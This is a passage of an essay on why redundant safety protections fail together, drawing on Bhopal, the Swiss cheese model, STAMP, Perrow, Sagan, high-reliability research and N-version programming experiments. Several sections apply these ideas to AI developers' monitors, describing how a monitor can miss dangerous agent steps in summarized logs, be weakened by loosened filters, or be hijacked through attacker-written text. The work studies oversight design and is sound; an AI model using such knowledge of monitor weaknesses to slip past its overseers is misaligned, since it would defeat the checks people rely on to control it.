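| Slip blind, a disk that seals off a pipe while workers wash it | Nobody had inserted one | Cost cuts had removed the supervisor for that shift, and nobody replaced the absent worker whose job it was | Leveson |
| Refrigeration of the MIC tanks | Off since June, leaving the MIC at 15–20°C instead of 5°C or below | Managers wanted to save money, and used the coolant elsewhere in the plant | Leveson, Broughton |
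| High-temperature alarm | No use as a warning | Managers raised its threshold from 11°C to 20°C to suit the warmer tanks, or staff disconnected it | Leveson, Loss Prevention Bulletin |
| Standby tank for emergencies | Held about a tonne of substandard MIC | The plant also used this tank to store substandard product | *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, Loss Prevention Bulletin |
| Scrubber to neutralize escaping gas | On standby and too small | Staff did not recognize that the danger remained after MIC production stopped; the designers had planned for small leaks | Loss Prevention Bulletin, Leveson |
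| Flare tower to burn escaping gas | Out of service and too small | The plant kept a full tank of MIC during repairs; the designers had planned for small leaks | National Academies, Leveson |
| Water curtain to bring down escaping gas | Reached 40–50 feet, while the gas came out at 108 feet | Nobody acted on an audit's advice to strengthen it | Leveson |
| Warning siren | Sounded two hours after staff detected the leak, then stopped after five minutes | Company policy called for only five minutes; the siren already went off 20 to 30 times a week | Leveson |

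Operators noticed the rising pressure at about 11 p.m., but it was still within normal limits and they took no action. By about 12:15 a.m. the gauge had reached the top of its scale. A supervisor ran to start the scrubber's pumps by hand. Later investigation suggested that the pumps worked, but the gas was at nearly two and a half times the pressure the scrubber could handle.

Nobody has settled how the water got in. Union Carbide's lawyers blamed sabotage, though the company's report also allowed that the water could have come from pipes that workers were washing without a slip blind. Leveson thinks her argument holds either way, because the plant was in a state where something else would have caused an accident. If it was sabotage, the missing slip blind no longer matters, but the other seven protections still failed.

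Three shared causes explain most of the failures in the table. Cost-cutting explains the missing slip blind and the lack of refrigeration, and indirectly the alarm failure, since a tank kept warm to save money would have set the alarm off constantly. The belief that the danger had ended with production explains why staff put the scrubber on standby, and perhaps why nobody hurried to repair the flare tower. The third cause is that the people who designed the scrubber, the flare tower and the water curtain had not prepared for such a large release. Whatever the legal merits of their case, the defense lawyers at the criminal trial made the same point when they argued that the scrubber was not defective because nobody had ever estimated that 28 tonnes of MIC vapor could escape in two hours.

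Greed alone does not explain why the safeguards at Bhopal failed. A well-funded plant with the same equipment would still have had a scrubber too small for the job. But all three causes came from the companies that designed and ran the plant, and the causes reinforced each other. For example, refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, which might have given the staff time to use the safeguards that still worked.

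The plant had plenty of warnings. A leak of phosgene, another toxic gas, killed a worker in December 1981. In 1982 a team from Union Carbide reported leaking valves, faulty gauges and pipe-cleaning without slip blinds, and Leveson writes that the plant made none of the recommended changes. The chemical engineer who managed the MIC unit resigned a year before the disaster in protest at falling safety standards, and an electrical engineer replaced him. That year the plant had a similar but much less serious leak, and nobody identified its root causes. Vaughan found the same pattern at NASA, where staff saw warnings, nothing terrible followed, and operations continued.

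In *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010), the Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal found the Indian company's managers criminally negligent. It blamed the design, poor maintenance and poor management, and found that the refrigeration had been turned off without written approval from any expert or authority. The managers' lawyers replied that the refrigeration still worked, that staff used it when moving MIC into drums, and that it could not have prevented the escape. Government scientists told the court that the plant did not need to store so much MIC. In *A Hazard Analysis of Human Factors in Safety-critical Systems Engineering*, Chambers describes Bhopal as a common-cause fault that disabled four separate safety measures, but he locates the cause in staff who failed to follow safe procedures, whereas the court found fault higher up the organization.

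### Leveson's argument against independence

Leveson argues that the protections at Bhopal failed together because of the same management and engineering decisions, not by coincidence. Under the usual calculation of risk, an analyst would have estimated how often the scrubber, the flare tower, the refrigeration and the other protections were out of service, multiplied the probabilities and concluded that the chance of losing all of them at once was too remote to consider. She argues that people who predict risks this way routinely arrive at impossibly small numbers, and that analysts often leave out organizational causes because they have no failure rate for them. She concludes that engineers need a different model of accidents.

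Leveson also criticizes Reason, who wrote that a hazard is very unlikely to find a gap in every defense at the same moment. The criticism seems unfair, since Reason counted Bhopal among the disasters that began with managers' decisions, but he did make both claims. His 1990 paper called the chance that an isolated act would get through a highly protected system "vanishingly small", and a few lines later it traced many of the gaps to the organization. The invented model shows how both claims can be true. In the good state, a dangerous event gets past all three safeguards once in 8,000 times. In the bad state, it gets past them more than one time in five. Reason's small probability describes a healthy organization, and Leveson objects that analysts apply it to every organization.

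### The problem with learning from disasters

A skeptic can accept this account of Bhopal and still deny that it shows how often safeguards fail together. Investigators study disasters, and a disaster in a well-protected system happens only when every protection has failed. Their reports on such systems will therefore all describe joint failure, even if the protections were independent.

Suppose that 10,000 dangerous plants each have five protections, and each protection is out of service 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. At any moment, each plant would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of having all five out, so there would be about a 10% chance that at least one plant was in that state. If that state typically lasted a month, it would occur about 36 times in 30 years. An inspector who visited only those plants would find Bhopal's list of broken equipment each time, produced purely by coincidence.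 Leveson's remark about a once-in-a-lifetime coincidence is much less convincing once all the world's plants are counted.

Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because an investigator who already knows the outcome can connect almost any failure to a management decision. Nearly every company has tight budgets, overdue repairs and ignored audits, and most never have a disaster. Reason conceded that his theory would be worth little if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reports that investigations across industries have found similar causes behind very different accidents, but those causes may be just as common where no accident occurred. The same problem applies to the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, most of which became public only after something had gone wrong.

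Defenders of the organizational argument can point out that much of the evidence at Bhopal was visible before the accident, without hindsight. The auditors reported their findings in 1982, and the refrigeration was shut off six months before water entered the tank. The reasons for the failures also matter as much as their number. If the failures were coincidental, an investigator should find unrelated causes, such as a corroded pipe and a sick technician. At Bhopal, one decision to cut costs led to several of the failures. This is good evidence that organizational causes can disable many protections at once, though it doesn't show how often they do.

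Comparisons that include organizations without disasters avoid the selection problem. Reason cites a 1983 study by Kjellén of safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise alike. Top managers' concern for safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by the quality of the company's safety information. Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, which also handled MIC, never let it rise above 5°C, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Both comparisons suggest that management affects safety, but neither shows that bad management makes separate protections fail together. Careless managers could have more accidents simply because each protection is worse.

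The best way to tell these possibilities apart is to count near misses. In the invented model, if the three safeguards were independent, about 26 events would get past exactly two safeguards for every one that got past all three. With the shared bad state, the ratio would be only about 2.3 to one. Records of disasters can't distinguish the two cases, because they contain only the events that got past all three. An organization that recorded every failure of every safeguard, including harmless ones, could tell within a few years whether its safeguards were independent or shared a bad state.

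## Objections to the Swiss cheese model and to redundancy itself

Counting near misses layer by layer makes sense only if each safeguard clearly either works or fails. Using that count to justify another safeguard also assumes that the new one leaves the others unchanged. Critics reject both assumptions. Nancy Leveson and several other safety researchers argue that accidents often don't happen the way Reason's Swiss cheese model shows. Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan argue that extra protection can make a system more dangerous, which would weaken the case for adding layers even if the model were accurate.

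### Dominoes and cheese

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents, compared an accident to a row of five dominoes. They stood for a person's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that Reason reinvented this model with slices of cheese in place of dominoes. She objects that he reduced an accident to a chain of failures with a single root cause, overemphasized human error and overlooked decisions made years earlier. In a 2011 article she adds that the cheese model assumes the barriers are independent and treats it as partly random whether the holes line up.

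Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that Leveson has misread the logic of the model. A falling domino is a sufficient cause of the next one's fall if nothing else changes. A hole in a slice is only a necessary cause of the accident. The accident would not have happened without it, but it doesn't produce the next hole, and the second barrier will normally stop whatever got past the first. Hopkins adds that Reason's 1997 book traces the holes to workplaces and organizations, allows for several causes at once, and describes weaknesses that lie dormant for years. Reason's model also covers the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, although no unsafe act by a crew contributed to either.

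Hopkins is right about this, and Leveson's complaints about dominoes, root causes and blaming operators apply to simplified uses of the model. Hopkins's defense of the model is weaker on the independence of barriers. He concedes that they are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says this is not the fault of the model.

His own example is the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout, which destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. In *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), he describes how staff who believed that cement had sealed the well skipped a further test of the cement, explained away an alarming pressure test, and then paid less attention to signs that oil and gas were entering the well. One mistaken belief had weakened each later check. Drawing the checks as separate slices doesn't rule out this kind of failure, but it doesn't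 prompt anyone to look for it.

Sidney Dekker raised this problem in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002). He found the model useful for thinking about how complicated failure is, but objected that it leaves out what the holes are, why they exist, why they move and how they line up. He also noted that layers can support or erode one another. Hopkins answers a different argument, from a later book by Dekker, that accident investigations have little value because nobody can know enough about a workplace to predict its future. Hopkins replies that investigators don't need to predict anything, only to find conditions without which the accident would not have happened and change them. That is a good defense of investigations, but it doesn't explain how holes line up.

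The Swiss cheese picture leaves so much open that people interpret it differently. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Most correctly took a slice for a barrier and a hole for a failure, but only half understood that the arrow through the holes was a path to an accident, and only 30% counted an active error as a hole. Most thought that fixing a hole would make a system safer, but few thought that adding a barrier would.

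Reason's earlier drawings of the model contained more information than the famous 2000 version. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, his 1993 version had a separate path from managers' decisions directly to the barriers, which he added after studying accidents such as *Challenger*. That path shows how one organization can weaken several safeguards without any mistake by front-line staff. The 2000 diagram leaves out this path, along with latent conditions that its accompanying text mentions, so anyone who learned the model from that diagram alone would have missed the part that matters most for common-cause failure.

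Erik Hollnagel goes further in *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004), calling the model "complex linear" because it explains an accident by adding latent conditions to unsafe acts along a single line. That kind of explanation encourages people to prevent accidents by strengthening barriers. He prefers systemic models, in which causes and effects act on each other. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that a model that includes senior managers already looks at the whole system. It does, but it shows influence running only from earlier layers to later ones. If a monitor catches many problems and managers respond by relaxing the tests, the last layer has affected an earlier one, which the model can't show.

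In a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, written with Hollnagel and Jean Pariès, Reason conceded that no experiment could refute his model and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. The hosts of The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, rejected this as the worst excuse an academic can give. It is a reasonable excuse for a teaching aid, but slices with holes are compatible with both independent failures and failures that all have one cause. The model therefore can't show how much protection several layers give, though counting how often they fail together can.

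### Accidents in which no layer fails

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the jolt of its legs unfolding produced a signal that the software interpreted as touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. Leveson uses the case to argue that accidents can happen without any component failing. The sensors and software met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact, so an investigator looking for a broken barrier would not find one.

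Her alternative, set out in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (2004), is the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a matter of control. A legislature controls a regulator, the regulator controls a company, managers control engineers, and engineers and operators control a machine. Each level sets limits on the level below and needs feedback on whether those limits hold. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, for example because a controller fails to act, does something unsafe, acts at the wrong time, or stops too early.

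In STAMP, a controller needs a goal, the power to act, feedback, and an accurate idea of the state of what it controls. The Air Force operator had the power to open the second relief valve, but a misleading light had given him a false idea of the state of the first.

Suppose an AI developer has a monitor that alerts a review team, which can suspend customers' accounts. The Swiss cheese model treats this safeguard as one slice, with a hole representing the share of misuse it fails to detect. A STAMP analyst would also ask whether the team is allowed to suspend the company's largest customer and whether anyone tells the team when the AI model changes, because the monitor could detect every case of misuse without preventing any harm if the team doesn't respond effectively.

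Safeguards can also interact as the parts of the lander did. To save storage, one team might replace the full logs of long tasks with summaries, while another builds a monitor that reads those logs. Both systems could meet their specifications, yet the monitor might miss a dangerous step because the summary left it out.

Hopkins sees nothing wrong with STAMP and considers it very similar to Reason's approach. He is partly right, since Reason drew a version in 1995 that had two-way arrows and described an accident as a loss of control. But STAMP also covers harm that arises when every safeguard works as specified, which the Swiss cheese model leaves out. Applying STAMP takes much longer than drawing slices, because an analyst has to map who controls what, and it gives no estimate of how often harm will occur.

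### Drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer whose work influenced both Reason and Leveson, explained why safeguards tend to get worse. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt beyond the first, the work becomes unbearable beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers push for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and people look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move people toward the accident boundary, which is hard to see until someone crosses it.

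Like Reason, Rasmussen thought that defense in depth hides the decay of any single protection. He argued that how far someone can safely violate one protection depends on how far others have violated the rest, which no one person can see. In his example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, decisions about the ship, the harbor and the timetable seemed sensible to the separate people who made them, but together they left no safety margin.

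Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 5% of dangerous events, so all three miss one event in 8,000. If two years of small compromises raise each miss rate to 20%, all three will miss one in 125. The combined miss rate has risen 64-fold, compared with fourfold for each safeguard, but nearly all the additional misses by individual safeguards are harmless because another safeguard catches the event.

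*Pure reason*, a Safeguard magazine essay on Reason's work, similarly criticizes the cheese as a static metaphor that could not capture the gradual loss of control, even though Reason drew one version with a mouse nibbling at a slice. Reason's statement in 2000 that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving partly answers this criticism, because it shows that he didn't think the holes were fixed. But holes that moved at random would close as often as they opened, whereas Rasmussen argued that cost and workload keep pushing them open. Latent conditions can account for this pressure, since a manager's budget can be one, but the picture doesn't show it. *Hot cheese*, a paper on harm to patients, therefore proposes a more flexible replacement.

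Drift strengthens the organizational argument because the same pressures act on every layer. It also means a developer can't measure its safeguards once and rely on the result.

### Normal accidents

Perrow, a sociologist, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, which means that failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately understand. They are also tightly coupled, which means that steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

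Perrow's main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and backup pumps started. But workers had left a valve closed on each of the two backup lines, so no water got through. Then a relief valve on the reactor opened and stuck, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. *Book Review*, an account of Perrow's theory on an Ohio University website, describes how operators form a tentative idea of what is wrong and judge what they see against it. They have little reason to question the idea as long as the first few results fit.

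Redundancy, the usual protection against failing parts, also adds parts that can interact. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced potential common-mode (roughly, common-cause) failures to "adding complexity to system designs". Engineers had often added that complexity to make the system safer. In 1966 part of the fuel melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit after a piece of zirconium came loose and blocked the coolant. The designers had added the zirconium late in the project as an extra safety measure.

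Perrow also thought that no organization could manage such systems well. People facing unexpected interactions need the freedom to investigate and improvise, which calls for decentralized authority, but tight coupling calls for immediate, rehearsed obedience to central orders. An organization can't easily provide both.

It's unclear whether AI developers run systems of this kind. Large models behave in ways that their developers don't fully understand, so unexpected interactions are likely, but how tightly the systems are coupled varies more. A team that finds a flaw a week before a release can postpone the release, while a model that is changing files on a customer's computers may finish before anyone reads an alert. If Perrow is right, extra safeguards should be safer in release decisions than in live operation.

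### Three ways an extra safeguard can backfire

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested Perrow's theory against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the base were lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear weapons on board. Had it hit the base, the loss of the radar and its communications could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, which is the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

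After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could leave the plants less secure and described three ways this might happen.

The first is a common-mode error. Sagan's example is the choice of how many engines to put on a large airliner. An extra engine can keep the plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose that each engine stops harmlessly with probability $p$ and destroys the plane with probability $k$, and that the plane can fly on one engine. With $n$ engines, the chance of losing the plane is roughly

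$$p^n + nk.$$

If each engine stops on one flight in 1,000 and destroys the plane on two flights in a million, a plane with one engine is lost about 1,002 times in a million flights. A second engine cuts that to five, but a third raises it to six and a fourth to eight. Adding an engine to a plane that has $n$ helps only if $p^n(1-p)$ is larger than $k$, where $p$ is the chance that an engine stops and $k$ is the chance that it destroys the plane. As engines are added, $p^n(1-p)$ shrinks quickly while $k$ stays the same, so even a small chance of a destructive failure limits how many engines are worth having.

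A guard who is working with the attackers is the equivalent of an exploding engine. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an accomplice, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including one, and a force of 20 has about an 18% chance.

The second way is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to make up for it. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), a comment on Sagan's paper, describes a case in which a second check failed for a similar reason. In 1994 two US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently, but he couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The second pilot's reply added no information but made the mistaken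 identification seem better checked than it was.

The third way is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. Sagan's example is the trust NASA's managers placed in *Challenger*'s backup O-ring. With only one ring in the joint, they might have taken the engineers' warnings more seriously.

These mechanisms are plausible, but examples of them don't show how strong they are. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. This shows that the logic is consistent, but not that real guards behave this way. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, goes further, arguing that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security.

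### How much depends on the assumptions

The most useful reply came from Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security. Sagan had illustrated shirking by assuming that one guard alone would be 75% effective and that each additional guard would subtract 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, so that in a force of six, each guard is worthless. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) changed only the assumptions. In two of his versions, each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. In another, a lone guard is only 10% effective and each new one multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2, until the force reaches ten.

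The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each set of assumptions.

| Number of guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 | Bunn: start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
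| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | nearly 100% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumptions, a third guard makes the plant slightly less secure, while under the last version of Bunn's, nine guards are far better than three. No public data could settle which set of assumptions was closest to the truth. Bunn thought it implausible that each guard's effectiveness would fall to zero with only a handful of guards, because many facilities employ large guard forces and the people experienced in running them evidently don't believe this.

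He also gave reasons why a larger guard force could improve security. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also adopt a rule that nobody performs a critical task alone, which protects against insiders. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 probably wouldn't be.

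Bunn also added to Sagan's list of dangers. A plant that expands its guard force in a hurry may make existing guards work longer hours, check recruits less carefully, shorten their training, or hold down pay. He cites interviews and other evidence that all of this was happening at some plants after regulators ordered more security following the 2001 attacks. An AI developer that adds a monitor just before a launch could have a similar problem if the engineers who build it would otherwise have tuned the filter.

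Sagan's argument showed that guards shouldn't be treated as identical parts that have no effect on each other's performance. He acknowledged that it didn't show that plants should have fewer guards. The argument is enough to rule out simply multiplying failure rates, but it doesn't refute the weaker case that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make for stacking safeguards.

### Organizations that make redundancy work

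While Perrow studied failures, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, then at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to have far fewer failures than the danger of their work would suggest. They observed American aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and an electric utility. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory.

Sailors on an aircraft carrier launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, near fuel and weapons, while new crew members constantly replace experienced ones. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) attributes carriers' safety partly to overlapping checks. Many people listen to the same radio conversations and watch the same landing, and any of them can speak up if something sounds wrong. Even a junior sailor can stop flight operations. The overlap looks wasteful,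 but it gives the crew several chances to notice each error.

Unlike Sagan's guards, who shirk because someone else is watching, the sailors treat watching each other as part of the job. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick attributed the difference to culture. In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), he argued that shared assumptions let people act on their own and still coordinate, because they would interpret a situation in much the same way. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck. Planes in the air had to land elsewhere while the crew searched for it, and the next day his superiors publicly commended him. An organization with the same rule about lost tools would have received fewer reports if it had punished him.

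La Porte and Paula Consolini used similar observations to answer Perrow's argument that an organization can't be both centralized and decentralized. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), they described organizations that switch between the two. On an ordinary day, people follow the hierarchy. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. In an emergency, everyone follows a plan they have rehearsed many times.

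People who share assumptions can also miss the same dangers. Overlapping checks catch a lost tool because the crew already knows that tools on the deck are dangerous, but they are less likely to catch a danger that nobody on board has considered.

Sagan also objected that the American nuclear forces had a long list of near misses, even though they had plenty of money, strict discipline and a strong interest in avoiding accidents, all of which should have made them highly reliable. La Porte protested in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had set out to describe how unusually reliable organizations work, and had not claimed that good management prevents every accident. If so, the theories conflict less than they seem to. But the Berkeley group chose organizations for their good records, so its studies can't show how many others have the same habits and still have disasters. Studying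 only disasters such as Bhopal creates the reverse problem.

Carriers also practice the same dangerous operation thousands of times, see their errors within seconds and can afford duplicate staff. AI developers change their models every few months, and a monitor's failure may leave no trace. Developers could fairly quickly copy how carriers treat people who report problems, but the long practice that makes the overlapping checks effective would be much harder to copy.

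### Adding one more AI safeguard

Suppose a developer sells a model that works for hours on customers' computers. Training and filters let through 1% of dangerous tasks. The developer considers adding a second AI model that reads each action and stops any task that looks dangerous. Tests suggest this monitor would miss 60% of the dangerous tasks that the other safeguards let through. On the stacking view, adding the monitor would cut the share of dangerous tasks that get past every safeguard from 1% to 0.6%.

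Sagan would ask whether the filter still misses only 1% of dangerous tasks once the monitor is added. If engineers trust the monitor and loosen the filter to please customers, the filter's miss rate might rise to 2%. Then 1.2% of dangerous tasks would get past both layers, more than the 1% that got past the filter alone. The monitor makes the developer less safe whenever the filter's miss rate rises above about 1.67%. The developer could also overcompensate by letting the model handle more sensitive work because it now has a monitor. If that doubled the number of dangerous tasks while every miss rate stayed the same, 0.6% of the larger number would get through, which is more than 1% of the original number.

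Staff who review the monitor's alerts would be shirking if each assumed that a colleague or the monitor had already examined a case. The common-mode danger comes from the monitor's access. It reads text that attackers may have written and can interfere with customers' work, so someone who takes control of it can do damage that would be impossible without the monitor.

Perrow's theory raises a different worry, about unintended interactions. The monitor might correctly stop a suspicious task halfway through moving a database and leave the customer with neither the old copy nor the new one. A monitor that only sends alerts wouldn't cause this accident, but it might be too slow to prevent others. Perrow would expect more of these interactions as the developer adds safeguards that act automatically, and he wouldn't expect better testing to find them all.

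On Rasmussen's account, the monitor would work well at first, but people would adjust to it and the other layers would gradually weaken under pressure from cost and workload. A measurement in the first month would exaggerate the lasting benefit. Leveson would expect little improvement unless somebody receives the monitor's reports, understands the current version of the model, and has the authority to stop a profitable customer's task.

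High-reliability researchers would expect how much a monitor helps to depend on the staff. It gives a team another chance to catch an error if the team rehearses responses and thanks people for reporting a false alarm or a missed attack, but it helps much less if the team treats alerts as obstacles to a launch.

These predictions differ enough to test. Bunn suggested settling the argument about guards with mock attacks, which American nuclear facilities already run, and wanted people outside the guard force to design them. A developer could run mock attacks with the monitor on and with it off, then repeat both a year later. If the older safeguards had weakened, the tests with the monitor off would show it. Shirking would be harder to detect, because guards pay more attention when they know they are being tested, and so would the staff who review alerts. To measure shirking, the developer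 would have to slip mock attacks into ordinary work without telling the reviewers which cases were tests.

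## How often redundant protections have failed together when measured

Software engineers ran a similar test in the 1980s on N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program from one specification, the computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the answer. Its advocates hoped that people working separately would make different mistakes. Airbus used two versions to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

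### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a small program for an anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

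Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same mistake from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

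The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and on two of those cases eight did.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how many joint failures chance alone would produce. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and the versions fail independently, the probabilities that none of them fails and that exactly one fails are

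$$P_0 = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{27}), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i \frac{P_0\, p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The probability that two or more fail is $1 - P_0 - P_1$. If failures were independent, the measured failure rates would give about 126 such cases in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case. But version 20 failed on all 323 cases that version 8 failed.

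Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions. For instance, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student forgot that the angle at one of the points could be 180 degrees as well as 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

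Programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. Many of the faults that caused joint failures seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They caused failures on the same inputs because of what the programs had to compute for those inputs. An auditor who finds no shared flaw in two safeguards could therefore still be wrong to conclude that they fail independently.

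### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Avizienis argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment measured only a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers, and that proper methods would have removed most of the faults. His own group had produced six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that his group had counted faults in the code rather than joint failures, and had never tested for independence. His programmers were also students, although they were paid and worked in pairs over a summer.

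The critics also thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the resulting programs were far more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27% of its test cases, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the UCLA testers may have picked difficult cases. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of another program. It found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures, perhaps because testers shared the programmers' blind spots.

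Knight and Leveson had the better argument on another complaint, that their program was too small to leave much room for different designs. Their specification was short because it described only what the program should do. The 64-page UCLA specification also described the algorithms, which pushed the programmers toward the same design.

The best answer to the critics is that other researchers got the same result. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected 20 versions of a program from four universities, using methods close to those of the UCLA flight-control study. It also rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

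Avizienis could still be right that better methods reduce the number of joint failures. Nobody in the dispute had run the controlled comparison needed to find out. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence didn't hold for their program and didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless.

### Why people who never meet fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how redundant programs can fail together even when their programmers don't influence one another. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and different programmers tend to get the same hard ones wrong.

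Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input $x$. This is the difficulty of the input. If two people work separately, the probability that both their versions fail on that particular input is $\theta(x)^2$, so for any one input the versions are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will come up. The failure rate of one version is the average difficulty, $E[\theta]$, and the chance that both versions fail is the average of the squared difficulty:

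$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the result of assuming independence. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically all inputs are equally hard. If one version has failed, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail as well.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with a made-up program that can receive only five inputs.

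| Input | How often it occurs | Chance that a random version fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A single version fails 0.58% of the time. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, 110 times as often. Nearly all of the risk comes from inputs 3 and 4, which most programmers get wrong. The same mathematics applies to the invented organization that is sometimes in a bad state, with the organization's state in place of the input's difficulty.

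In this example, a majority vote among three versions fails 0.63% of the time, slightly more often than one version alone, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard inputs. Layered safeguards do better, since one that works may be enough. Ten versions would all fail together on about one in 6,600 inputs, which is much less often than a single version fails but far more often than if their failures were independent.

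The difficulty model suggests that AI safeguards will fail together even if completely separate teams build them, because some attacks are harder to recognize than others. How much this matters depends on how the difficulty varies, and Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence about that variation even for ordinary programs.

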